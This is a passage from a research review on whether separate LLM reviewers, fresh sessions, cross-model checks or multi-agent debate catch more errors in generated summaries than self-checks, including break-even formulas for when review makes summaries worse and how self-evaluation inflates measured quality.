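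The researchers' estimate of how much of this overlap comes from hard questions depends on how they measured difficulty. The correlation between leading models stayed at about 0.47 after controlling for which questions were hard for small open models, but fell to 0.28 after controlling for which were hard for other leading models. Some questions therefore seem to be hard for leading models in particular.

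Even judges with a different design can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", Jev from TypeSafe and the Decider from Perplexity, with language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The decision models give a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. All the models graded texts such as essays and chatbot replies against written criteria. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96 percent of the time, and on the Decider's, 87 percent. If the errors were independent, the language models would have given the same wrong verdict about half the time in both cases.

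The human labels may account for part of the overlap. Jev made 72 confident errors on texts with several human raters, and in 62 of those cases the raters disagreed about the item. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If a label is wrong, every judge that reads the text correctly will appear to make the same error. Training is another possible cause, since the Decider's training code uses an OpenAI model to label some of its examples.

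### Choosing a reviewer that makes different errors

Hossain and colleagues also compared leading models with small open ones on the same questions and found an average error correlation of only 0.07. Their figures and the joint-miss formula suggest that when a leading model chose the wrong answer, a small model would be right about 57 percent of the time. Another leading model was right in only 46 percent of those cases.

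This doesn't make the small models good reviewers, because they would also be wrong on about a third of the questions that the leading model got right, compared with about 6 percent for a second leading model. In a summarization pipeline, such mistakes would be false alarms. With only two answers to choose from, even a coin toss would correct half of the leading model's errors, so low correlation is useful only in a reviewer that is also accurate.

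The benefit of adding a second reviewer also depends on which reviewer is already in place. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested three judges on chains of reasoning into which researchers had inserted faulty steps. In 79.8 percent of the examples, all three caught the fault. GPT-4.1 missed 40 faults that both other judges caught, while o4-mini missed only four that both others caught. Adding o4-mini to GPT-4.1 would therefore catch at least 40 more faults, but the reverse might catch as few as four more.

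A designer would ideally be able to predict such differences without a large collection of labelled errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to do so from the models' writing. They measured how much the text of two responses, x and y, had in common by compressing them separately and together. If C is the length of a compressed text, the distance between the responses is:

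distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

If two responses each compress to 100 bytes and the two joined compress to 160, the distance between them is 0.6. Two responses with no shared patterns would need about 200 bytes when joined, giving a distance near 1. The researchers then used shuffled text to remove the part of the distance that came only from how often each character appeared.

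Tieman and Markou applied this measure to 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts, and separately counted the wrong answers that pairs of models shared on ten benchmarks. On all ten benchmarks, pairs that wrote more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers, after controls for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.22, which is too weak for choosing a particular reviewer with confidence. Differences in the meaning of the responses did not predict fewer shared errors, so two models can write summaries with different content and still tend to make the same mistakes. They did not test whether choosing models by this measure improves a system that combines them.

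### Disagreement between models as a warning

When two models do not share an error, their disagreement can reveal it without an answer key. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model write an answer and measured how improbable a second model found it. If x is the question, yₜ the answer's token at position t, T the number of tokens and p the second model's probability, its surprise is:

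surprise = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

The researchers tested how well this score separated wrong answers from right ones. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, a wrong answer had a higher score than a right one in 73 percent of comparisons on average, where chance would give 50 percent. Using the first model's own uncertainty instead gave 59 percent. On some trivia tests, however, the first model's own uncertainty was the better signal. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

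Averaging over tokens makes the method less suited to summaries. Suppose the correct date is 14 April, and the second model gives "14" a probability of 0.9 and "24" a probability of 0.01. If the answer is only that one token, writing "24" multiplies the surprise score by 90. In a summary of 60 tokens, the same error raises the score by only about 8 percent. A designer could look for individual improbable tokens instead, but many of those would be unusual wording, not errors. An omission produces no token to score. If the second model would also have written "24 April", the wrong date won't raise the score.

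*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured how many errors a system misses when it relies on disagreement between models to flag them. Three small open models judged short factual claims in which the researchers had altered a number. Without reference text, a majority of the models accepted 43 percent of the false claims. When the system checked a claim against a reference only if the models disagreed, it still accepted 20 percent, all of which the three models had unanimously accepted. Checking every accepted claim against a reference removed all of these errors.

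### What must hold for summaries

None of these studies measured whether reviewers miss the same errors in whole summaries. Kim and colleagues and Tieman and Markou drew their findings mainly from questions with fixed answers, and the trend that Goel and colleagues found among more accurate models also comes mainly from such questions. Hossain and colleagues and Rao and Callison-Burch studied grading tasks. The correlations would apply to a summarization pipeline only if they persisted when the reviewer has the source and extended to errors that generators make by themselves.

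Giving models a source can considerably reduce the errors they all miss. In Zhou and Lin's tests without references, the models' misses correlated at 0.40 for altered numbers and 0.37 for altered names. With a reliable reference, unanimous misses disappeared. All three models also accepted 10 of 190 false scientific claims without a reference, but unanimously accepted none when given either a key passage or the full abstract of the relevant paper. Their misses were still correlated, at 0.25 with the passage and 0.11 with the abstract.

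A reference did not help with every error. The majority accepted 1 percent of self-contradictory claims without a reference and 14 percent with one. The models may have focused on comparing each claim with the reference and overlooked contradictions within the claim. A reviewer that only compares a summary with the minutes could similarly miss two sentences in the summary that contradict each other.

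The models in Kohli's test also had the text they needed, yet their errors remained strongly correlated. The results may differ because the tests required different kinds of judgement. Zhou and Lin's altered numbers and names clearly contradicted the reference, like the wrong date in the council summary. Many of Kohli's pairs required the models to judge what a text implies, which is more like deciding whether the minutes imply that higher fares drove passengers away. Shared errors are therefore more likely to survive a check against the source when they involve interpretation.

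A generator's own errors may be harder for a similar reviewer to catch than errors planted to test it. A program can plant an error by altering any number in a text, but the generator's own errors come from passages it tends to misread. If the reviewer tends to misread the same passages, tests with planted errors will overstate how many of the generator's errors the reviewer catches.

Judges' accuracy on real summaries doesn't show how often they make the same errors. *Averaging Bias* compared judges' verdicts with an annotator's on 492 sentences from summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14 percent of sentences, depending on the collection, and Llama 3.1 8B on as many as 29 percent. Two judges that are wrong on 12 and 25 percent of sentences would both be wrong on 3 percent if their errors were independent, but on 12 percent if the second judge was wrong on every sentence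 the first got wrong.

For omissions, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Fox and colleagues found that judges of several designs detected omissions poorly, so two reviewers may both miss most of them because they are hard to detect. But reviewers that each catch only a few may catch different ones, and then nearly all of the second reviewer's findings would be new. Determining which is true requires comparing which omissions each reviewer catches in the same summaries.

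## Whether separate reviewers catch more errors than self-checks

In an ideal test, a model would write several hundred summaries and people would mark every error in them. The same model and a different one would then look for those errors, with the same documents, instructions and number of attempts. Each available experiment does part of this. Some use real errors in summaries but don't have a model check its own drafts. Others compare self-checks with cross-model reviews, but they plant the errors and use texts about software. Together, the experiments test review by a second copy of the same model, in a new session, by a different model and by a group of reviewers in debate.

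### Two copies or two models

*MAMM-Refine* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment on summaries. It used TofuEval, a collection of interview summaries (MediaSum) and meeting summaries (MeetingBank). Human annotators had judged each sentence faithful or unfaithful and explained each fault. The reviewers were two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A reviewer read the document and one summary sentence, then answered whether the document supported the sentence. When two agents worked together, each saw the other's answer and could change its own, until they agreed or completed ten rounds.

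The table gives balanced accuracy in percent:

| Reviewer | MediaSum | MeetingBank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 72.1 | 76.5 |
| Claude alone | 72.7 | 77.7 |
| Two copies of GPT-4o | 72.5 | 75.5 |
| Two copies of Claude | 72.5 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4o with Claude | 74.3 | 80.2 |

A second copy of the same model raised one of the four scores by 0.4 points and lowered the other three. The mixed pair scored 1.6 points higher than Claude alone on MediaSum and 2.5 points higher on MeetingBank. These differences are small for test sets of 324 and 328 sentences. If a fifth of the MeetingBank sentences were unfaithful, catching three or four more of them would produce the gain there.

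In one analysis, the agents also had little to discuss because they agreed immediately on 751 of 813 sentences. They agreed on another 50 after one exchange, but their balanced accuracy on those was 52.7 percent, close to chance. Most of the remaining mistakes were therefore probably ones both agents had made from the start, as the research on correlated errors would suggest.

Pairing a model with a weaker one can reduce accuracy. When Wan and colleagues paired GPT-4o with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on MediaSum, balanced accuracy fell from 72.1 to 71.1 percent. The small model adopted GPT-4o's answer in 82 percent of their disagreements, adding nothing, and GPT-4o switched to the small model's wrong answer in the rest.

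Five other systems had written the summaries, so no reviewer in this experiment was checking its own work. The results show that a second copy adds little to the first, but not whether GPT-4o has more trouble finding errors in its own summaries.

### From finding an error to correcting it

Reviewers had more trouble finding unfaithful sentences than identifying what was wrong with them. When the researchers told a reviewer which sentences were unfaithful, GPT-4o's critique identified the same error as the human annotator 95 percent of the time, and Claude's did so 98.5 percent of the time. When the mixed pair had to find the unfaithful sentences first, its critiques identified the same error only 67 to 70 percent of the time, because it had missed about 29 percent of those sentences. Having two copies of a model write critiques and pick the better one changed these figures by less than 3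 percentage points.

The figures are approximate because GPT-4o labeled whether each critique matched the human one. On a sample of 50, its labels agreed less with those of two human annotators than the annotators' labels did with each other.

A second agent made little difference to revision. The researchers scored the revised summaries with MiniCheck, a small model trained to judge whether a document supports a sentence. The original summaries averaged 78.3. With critiques from two copies of Claude, a single GPT-4o agent raised the score to 84.6. Two copies of GPT-4o that each wrote a revision and chose the better one reached 84.9, and GPT-4o and Claude using the same method reached 83.4. When the mixed pair rewrote each other's revisions instead of choosing between them, the score was 81.4.

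The final design uses the best arrangement for each step. GPT-4o and Claude detect errors together, two copies of Claude write critiques, and two copies of GPT-4o revise. Here are the design's MiniCheck scores beside those of simpler pipelines. UltraChat is a third collection, which the researchers did not use to choose the design.

| Pipeline | MediaSum | MeetingBank | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
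| Original summaries | 74.4 | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| One GPT-4o agent revises, with no detection or critique | 77.6 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| One GPT-4o agent for each step | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.5 |
| Two copies of GPT-4o for each step | 79.9 | 87.0 | 79.9 |
| Two copies of Claude critique, two of GPT-4o revise, no detection | 81.7 | 86.7 | 80.8 |
| Full MAMM-Refine | 82.4 | 87.4 | 81.5 |

Most of the improvement came from having any review. Using GPT-4o alone for every step produced 60 percent of the full system's gain on MediaSum, 74 percent on UltraChat and 85 percent on MeetingBank. The paper marks no statistically significant difference in MiniCheck score between the GPT-4o-only pipeline and the full one. The last two rows differ only in whether the mixed pair first selects the sentences to criticize, which added 0.7 points on each collection.

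Nobody compared the original and revised summaries by hand. Wan and colleagues rated 25 final summaries, but only to check the second of their automatic graders, a version of GPT-4 that scores faithfulness from 1 to 5. The first grader, MiniCheck, is also imperfect, with a balanced accuracy of 69.8 percent on the human-labelled MeetingBank sentences, ten points below the mixed pair whose work it was grading. The gains of 4 to 8 points over the original summaries on MediaSum and MeetingBank are probably real, since both graders found them. One-point differences between teams of reviewers are too small to interpret.

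### A new session

Song's experiment compares a self-check in the old conversation with one in a new conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean, of which ten were pieces of code, ten were technical tutorials and ten were presentation scripts. Song then had the model plant five errors in each text, in separate sessions. The same model reviewed every text under four conditions, three times each:

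| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A single review in the same session found slightly more errors than a text-only review in a new session, but it also raised more false alarms. Their F1 scores differed by 1.5 points, which is not statistically significant. Tsui's finding that models overlooked errors placed in their own answers would have suggested a larger difference.

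The second review in the same session did significantly worse than the text-only review in a new session, and mostly produced more false alarms. But the instructions for the second review told the model to concentrate on parts it had not yet criticized. If the model left errors it had already reported off its second list, the scoring counted them as missed.

The first version of the paper stated that fresh-session review came first in all three runs, but Song later corrected this. Fresh-session review came first only in run 1, with an F1 of 37.2 percent against 25.7 percent for same-session review. In run 2, same-session review was ahead, 28.6 percent to 25.0 percent.

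Song also found a problem with the third same-session run. The script that created the result files already contained 92 percent of the error descriptions word for word, so Song could not confirm that they were the model's unedited output. In the corrected analysis, which leaves that run out, the fresh session's advantage is not statistically significant (p = 0.26). It would have been significant with the run included (p = 0.043).

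The remaining records of Claude's reviews are also unverified, because the session that ran the experiment transcribed them into files and kept no raw output. The program that matched findings to errors may have missed some of the fresh session's correct findings, because it looked for Korean keywords and 20 of that session's 30 reviews in run 1 were in English. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a new session helps.

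### A different model

In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), three other models reviewed the same 30 texts as Claude. Given the same text-only instructions, GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of 32.1 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29.0 and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash 27.0. None of these scores differed significantly from the 28.6 that Claude scored in a new session.

The case for using a different model is stronger when that model is added to the first reviewer than when it replaces it. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, or 56.7 percent. Two reviews by Claude, each in a new session, found 64, or 42.7 percent. The 14-point gain is statistically significant, although the 56.7 percent comes from one of the better combinations of runs. Across all combinations, mixed pairs found between 44.7 and 56.7 percent of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between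 30.0 and 42.7 percent.

GPT-5.4 may simply be a better reviewer of these texts. In the run that produced the 56.7 percent figure, its single review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. In a fairer comparison, on the 29 texts with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference of 4.1 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so it could be due to chance. The experiment can't separate the effect of a reviewer's independence from the effect of its capability, because it has only one strong outside reviewer and one model that wrote the texts.

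The two models found partly different errors. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. If their misses had been independent, the pair would have found about 96 errors instead of 85. The joint-miss formula gives a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total by only two errors.

The ranking depended on the kind of text. On tutorials, every condition with an outside model had a higher F1 (30.1 to 42.1 percent) than every condition with Claude (17.4 to 24.5). On code, Claude in a new session had the highest F1, at 40.7 percent, compared with 37.2 for GPT-5.4. Song conjectures that the model that wrote the code shares an understanding of its structure, while an outside model brings different expectations to a document. Each category has only ten texts. A summary is more like a tutorial than like code, but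 these reviewers had no source document, so their task was closer to checking the council summary without the minutes.

In a small test, each model reviewed 12 news articles three times. The fact-checking site PolitiFact had examined the articles, which contained 43 known errors. GPT-5.4 found 76.7 percent of the errors, Claude 55.8 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 51.2 percent. Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 86 percent, but that figure combines six reviews of each article, so it isn't comparable with the single-model results. More than five in six findings matched no known error.

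Outside reviewers also raised their own kind of false alarm, claiming that real tools or features connected with Claude did not exist. In the software experiment, an automatic classification attributed 136 of their 1,995 false alarms to this mistake. A reviewer of summaries could make the same mistake about a recent event or an unfamiliar name, unless it gives the source priority over its own knowledge.

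### Reviewers in debate

Debate is supposed to make reviewers examine each other's reasons instead of just counting votes. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) applies it to summaries in a system called MADISSE. Four agents running the same model each receive the source and the summary. The system tells two of them that they believe the summary is faithful and the other two that they believe it is unfaithful, regardless of which is true. They argue for up to three rounds and may change their minds. If they still disagree, further agents read the arguments and decide by majority vote. A larger version runs three such debates separately and combines the results.

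With Llama 3 70B as the model, the results on whole MeetingBank summaries were:

| Method | Unfaithful summaries caught | Faithful summaries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | 42.9% | 6.6% |
| Debate without assigned positions | 41.8% | 3.6% |
| Debate with assigned positions | 73.5% | 25.0% |
| Three debates with assigned positions | 67.4% | 12.5% |

Debate alone achieved very little. The large change came from assigning positions to the agents, which changed only their roles, since they all ran the same model. Koupaee and colleagues point out that a model told that a summary is unfaithful can often find valid reasons it would otherwise have missed. The same instruction will also produce bad reasons for rejecting good summaries, which the debate has to filter out. It only partly succeeded, since the share of faithful summaries flagged as unfaithful nearly quadrupled.

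The agents' starting positions also affect how readily the system flags a summary as unfaithful. On MediaSum, the researchers ran three debates with five agents each. When three of the five started from "unfaithful", the system caught 63 percent of the unfaithful summaries and flagged 23 percent of the faithful ones. When three started from "faithful", it caught 28 percent and flagged 4 percent. If the arguments had decided the outcome, changing one agent's arbitrary starting position should have mattered much less.

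In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) compared how well a single agent, a debate, a panel and a layered system, in which later agents improve on earlier answers, found real errors in 200 discharge summaries. A model wrote half of the summaries and clinicians wrote the other half. Each system had to mark every passage that the hospital record did not support and explain why. Medical experts had marked the unsupported passages beforehand. The panel dropped any passage that fewer than two of its three specialists had marked, which made it stricter than SummQ's reviewers, which argue over a complaint that only one of them has raised.

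GPT-5.4-mini achieved the best result. Its F1 for checking summaries rose from 0.415 as a single agent to 0.497 in its best arrangement. Every agent in a system ran the same model, so the improvement didn't come from changing models, although the larger teams also used more computation.

The explanations did not show a matching improvement. Jang and colleagues counted hallucinated claims in the systems' explanations on this task and on two sets of medical questions. In 36 comparisons with a single agent, the rate clearly fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and clearly rose in eight, all with the other three models. This matters in a pipeline because the generator acts on the explanation. A reviewer that marks the right sentence in the council summary but gives the wrong reason could lead the generator to add a new error.

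Increasing the number of agents from three to seven changed the hallucination rate by at most 1.5 percentage points on the two sets of questions. Replacing one agent with a better model had a much larger effect. In the layered system, when GPT-5.4-mini replaced the small Llama 3.2 3B in only the final step, the share of the explanations' claims that contradicted the documents fell from 36.3 to 12.5 percent on the discharge summaries.

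### The same budget without a debate

A debate uses many times as much computation as a single review. With the same computation, a single reviewer could reason for longer, or answer the same question repeatedly and take a majority vote. Most experiments of this kind use questions with fixed answers.

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three small models debated for three rounds and beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three sets of questions. A majority vote over nine independent answers from one model used about as much compute. The debate did no better than this vote on two of the sets and was 2.3 points worse on the third. In teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6 to 87.2 percent with the first exchange and then stopped rising. These mixed teams corrected themselves more often, overturning 64 percent of wrong initial majorities, compared with 43 percent for teams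 of identical agents.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate did only slightly better than voting on average, because many gains and losses cancelled out. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate among copies of a model with the same model revising its answers alone, which is a form of self-check. On hard general-knowledge questions, three small models scored 2.7 to 6.0 points higher when revising alone than when debating, and used less than half as many tokens.

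*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports better results from debate and from a layered mixture of five models than from voting. With up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer, the best result was 68.7 percent for voting, 70.0 for debate and 71.4 for the mixture. Debate's advantage is small, and the mixture's may come from using different models, but we still can't safely conclude that voting is always as good.

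Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect little from extra agents. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can read, and M the messages that agents write for each other on the basis of C. Information theory then gives:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The messages are made from C, so they can't reveal more about the answer than C does. An agent that sees only the messages therefore has at most as much information about the answer as an agent that sees everything.

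Their experiments fit this. They gave single agents and five kinds of multi-agent system the same token budget for intermediate reasoning, on questions that require combining several facts. The single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest. At 500 tokens it averaged 39.0 percent, compared with 38.0 percent for debate.

The inequality applies less directly to a summary reviewer, which loses no evidence if it receives the source document as well as the draft. Tran and Kiela also note that the argument assumes a single agent makes full use of what it reads. Models often don't when a document is long or cluttered, as many that need summarizing are, and dividing the work may then help.

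Koupaee and colleagues come closest to an equal-budget test on summaries. Using GPT-4o-mini, they compared one debate with a majority vote over 40 independent answers. The debate had higher balanced accuracy on three of four collections. On MeetingBank, for example, it scored 74.4 percent against 68.6 for the vote, but on the news collection XSum it trailed by 72.9 to 74.6. Repeating a question 40 times does not help if the model tends to pass every summary, and the positions assigned to the debaters counteract that tendency. Telling a single reviewer to assume that the summary contains an error might have the same effect with less computation, but their comparisons do not include that option.

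### When review makes summaries worse

A reviewer that catches more errors can still leave the summaries worse if it also raises more false alarms. Suppose a reviewer flags 60 percent of the unfaithful sentences, and the generator repairs 80 percent of those. The reviewer also flags 15 percent of the faithful sentences, and the generator damages a fifth of those. The outcome depends on how good the drafts were:

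| In 1,000 sentences | 10% unfaithful | 3% unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful before review | 100 | 30 |
| Unfaithful, flagged and repaired | 48 | 14 |
| Faithful, flagged and damaged | 27 | 29 |
| Unfaithful after review | 79 | 45 |

The same reviewer removes 2.1 percentage points of error from the poorer drafts and adds 1.5 points to the better ones. If p is the share of unfaithful sentences, r the share of them that the reviewer flags, f the share of flagged errors that the generator repairs, a the false-alarm rate and d the share of false alarms that cause damage, the net gain is:

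gain = p × r × f − (1 − p) × a × d

Setting the gain to zero gives the error rate at which review stops being worthwhile:

break-even p = (a × d) / (r × f + a × d) = 0.03 / (0.48 + 0.03) ≈ 5.9%

Below 5.9 percent, this reviewer does harm. In the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, only 1.47 percent of sentences contained a hallucination.

Improving the reviewer's precision can help more than having it catch more errors. Halving its false alarms would lower the break-even rate from 5.9 to 3.0 percent, while catching every unfaithful sentence would lower it only to 3.6 percent.

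The invented flagging rates are fairly close to measured ones. The mixed pair in *MAMM-Refine* flagged about 71 percent of unfaithful sentences. Together with its balanced accuracy, this implies that it wrongly flagged around 16 percent of faithful sentences. With the same assumptions about repair and damage, its break-even rate would be 5.3 percent.

The repair rate of 80 percent may be too high. Jang and colleagues showed models the errors in their earlier explanations and asked them to answer again. GPT-5.4-mini's rate of statements contradicting the patient's documents fell by only 22 percent, and Llama 3.2 3B did not measurably improve. The models rewrote their explanations from scratch, however, and editing a single sentence of a summary may succeed more often.

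By the same calculation, the debate's advantage in the MADISSE results depends on how many drafts are unfaithful. If whole summaries are the items and the repair and damage rates stay the same, the single agent on MeetingBank breaks even when 3.7 percent of summaries are unfaithful. The debate with assigned positions breaks even at 7.8 percent, although it caught many more errors. It removes more errors than the single agent only when more than about 13 percent of the drafts are unfaithful. Running three debates lowers the break-even rate to 4.4 percent because it halves the false alarms.

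Revision may have made some summaries worse in Wan and colleagues' experiments. When GPT-4o revised summaries without a detection or critique step, the MiniCheck score fell from 82.1 to 76.9 on MeetingBank and from 77.6 to 75.8 on UltraChat. It rose only on MediaSum, where the original summaries had scored lowest. Wan and colleagues had instructed the model to copy a consistent summary unchanged and otherwise to make as few edits as possible. When Claude first selected the sentences to revise, the MeetingBank score was 81.9, so leaving the other sentences alone avoided nearly all of the loss.

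Ratings from the second grader, GPT-4, did not show this harm. They stayed at 3.6 out of 5 on MeetingBank and rose from 3.8 to 4.0 on UltraChat. The revisions may have introduced errors that GPT-4 missed, or MiniCheck may have penalized harmless rewording, but people would have had to read the summaries to find out.

The formula weights every error equally and leaves out omissions. A revision that restores the parking decision to the council summary could improve it overall, even if the revision also slightly misstates a bus figure. A designer who cares mainly about omissions may accept a reviewer that would be rejected under this formula.

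### Planted errors and natural errors

The rates in such a calculation should come from errors the generator actually makes, but Song's come from planted errors, which can mislead in several ways.

A reviewer's measured success depends on the mix of errors in the texts. Each of Song's texts contains exactly one factual error, one internal contradiction, one omission, one failure to consider the setting in which someone would use the text, and one passage that readers could misunderstand. In a new session, Claude found 48 percent of the factual errors but only 13 percent of the failures to consider the setting. The same reviewer would look much better if the generator mostly made factual errors, and worse if it mostly left things out.

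Planting errors also separates them from the reasoning that would normally produce them. The errors in Song's experiment came from separate sessions, so the drafting conversation contained no reasoning in their favour that could mislead a same-session review. The results may therefore overestimate how well same-session review works. They may also overestimate how well Claude reviews in a fresh session, since planted errors need not occur where Claude tends to make mistakes.

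The precision figures could be too low or too high. Song counted a finding as correct only if it matched a planted error, so if a reviewer found a mistake Claude had made on its own while writing a tutorial, that finding counted as a false alarm. The matching program could also credit a finding that named the right line but the wrong fault, and Song did not check the matches by hand.

In a partial check on natural errors, Song reanalysed public results from ReaLMistake, a collection of 900 expert-labelled answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. Each model had checked its own answers for errors under two different sets of instructions. Replacing one self-check with a check by Claude 3 Opus raised recall, the share of faulty answers caught, by only 0.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2. The replacement increased both recall and false alarms for GPT-4's answers and decreased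 both for Llama's. Claude seems to have been stricter than GPT-4 and more lenient than Llama, but not clearly better at telling good answers from bad. The large advantage of pairing different models did not reappear, although the models are old and the task was not summarization.

One drawback of natural errors is that people disagree about them. Koupaee and colleagues asked linguists to examine 770 sentences from the MeetingBank summaries, and 131 were ambiguous, meaning that the source supported the sentence under one reasonable reading but not under another. When the researchers removed these cases, the automatic reviewers agreed better with the human labels. Some of the errors counted as missed in TofuEval are therefore disagreements about meaning, unlike a library date deliberately changed from 14 to 24 April, which is clearly wrong.

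## Whether self-checking inflates measured quality

A reviewer that misses errors also makes it hard to tell how much the summaries have improved if its verdict serves as the measure of quality. In LLM-ReSum, the scores that decide when a draft is finished also appear to be the scores that the paper reports as improvement. A half-point rise in such a score could reflect an equal improvement in the summaries, a smaller one or none.

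### Measured change and real change

Score inflation is the amount by which a rise in measured quality exceeds the rise in real quality. If M is the measured score and R the real quality on the same scale, before (0) and after (1) review:

inflation = (M₁ − M₀) − (R₁ − R₀)

Suppose a judge gives the council summary 3.5 before revision and 4.5 afterwards, while its real quality rises from 3.5 to 3.8. The measured gain is 1.0 and the real gain is 0.3, so the inflation is 0.7. Nobody can observe real quality directly, so researchers usually substitute human ratings, which have errors of their own.

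Leniency alone does not cause inflation in this sense. A judge that gives every text half a point too much raises both scores equally, so the difference between them stays the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that adding a constant to every true score also leaves the ranking unchanged, so the highest-scored draft is still the best one. But leniency matters if the pipeline has a fixed passing mark, or if the new system was scored by a more lenient judge than the old one.

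Self-checking can greatly inflate the measured improvement in summaries even when the final score is close to people's ratings. In *SummIt*, the average score from the loop's own evaluator rose from 3.46 to 4.33, while people's ratings rose from 4.01 to 4.09. The evaluator's gain was 0.79 points larger than people's, but its final score was only 0.24 points higher because it was stricter than people at the start. This comparison assumes that a point from the evaluator is worth the same as a point from a person. Wahi warns that such gaps depend on the units of each score and recommends reporting both scores, not just the difference.

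### What a "passed review" label hides

Some pipelines show the reader no score, only a note that the summary passed review. Suppose 30 percent of summaries are bad, and the reviewer catches 40 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones:

| Of 100 summaries | Bad | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| Approved | 18 | 63 | 81 |

Of the 81 approved summaries, 18 (22 percent) are bad, compared with 30 percent of summaries before the review. The review has therefore helped a little, but a reader who takes the "approved" label to mean that a summary is sound will think it removed all the bad ones.

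In general, if p is the share of bad summaries, r the reviewer's recall and a its false-alarm rate:

bad share of approved summaries = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − a))

This reviewer would have to catch 89 percent of the bad summaries to bring the bad share down to 5 percent. Having the generator rewrite the flagged summaries doesn't solve the problem either. If it rewrites each one from scratch until a version passes, and its new drafts are bad as often as the old ones, all 100 summaries end up with the label and about 22 of them are bad.

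### A medical system with "self-verification"

*A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025) presents self-verification as a way to make medical summaries more trustworthy and reduce the need for human checks. Llama 2 and the small model Mistral 7B summarize patients' questions, answers to medical questions, and doctor-patient conversations. GPT-4 then compares each summary with one by GPT-3.5 and picks the better one or declares a tie.

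Despite the name, this is a check by a different model, because GPT-4 wrote none of the summaries. The system also never sends a summary back for revision. It could still protect patients by catching false statements, and the researchers tested how well it does this on 150 summaries. Four annotators had decided together which of those summaries contradicted the source or established medical knowledge.

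The paper reports a sensitivity of 65 percent for summaries of questions and 83.3 percent for summaries of conversations. Each figure is an average of two rates, the share of faulty summaries flagged and the share of sound summaries passed. Sensitivity normally means recall, which is only the first of these rates, so the 65 percent does not mean that the system caught about two thirds of the faulty question summaries.

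The other results imply that the system's true recall on question summaries was 30 percent. Of 100 question summaries, 10 contained a false statement. The system judged 93 of the 100 correctly and raised no false alarms, so all seven of its mistakes were misses, and it caught three of the ten faulty summaries. The published 65 percent is the average of this 30 percent and the 100 percent of accurate summaries that it approved. By the same reasoning, it caught two of the three faulty conversation summaries. If a hospital used only the approved question summaries, about 7 percent would still contain a false statement, compared with 10 percent without the check.

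The paper's main result has a similar weakness. GPT-4 agreed with at least one of four medical experts on 83 percent of the pairs, but all four experts gave the same verdict on only 19 percent. On the other pairs, the experts gave at least two of the three possible verdicts, so a judge choosing at random would match one of them at least two thirds of the time. Over all pairs, such a judge would match at least one expert at least about 60 percent of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the experts' majority verdict on about 52 percent.

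That figure is low partly because the experts often disagreed with one another. When Chen and colleagues compared each expert with the majority of the other three, they agreed 45 percent of the time on average. GPT-4 agreed with the same majorities 47 percent of the time. Its overall preferences were also close to the experts'. Excluding ties, GPT-4 preferred Llama 2 to GPT-3.5 in 66 percent of cases, and the experts did so in 68 percent. GPT-4 may therefore be adequate for comparing two models over many summaries, but much less so for assessing a single summary.

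On the three simpler collections, GPT-4 agreed with two laypeople more often than with the medical experts (64 percent against 51). When GPT-4 and the laypeople preferred a different summary from the experts, they often favored surface detail or smoother wording, while the experts cared more about clinical accuracy. This preference did little harm in the study because the verdicts were not used to make any decisions, but it would do more if a pipeline used GPT-4's verdicts to choose or revise its summaries.

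### Choosing the best-scored draft

A judge whose scores are right on average can still inflate measured quality if the pipeline uses those scores to choose a draft. Suppose a generator writes four drafts that all have a true quality of 4.0, and the judge's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The pipeline returns the draft with the highest score. The largest of four random errors is on average 1.03 standard deviations above zero, so the returned draft's score averages 4.0 + 1.03 × 0.5, or about 4.5, even though its true quality is 4.0.

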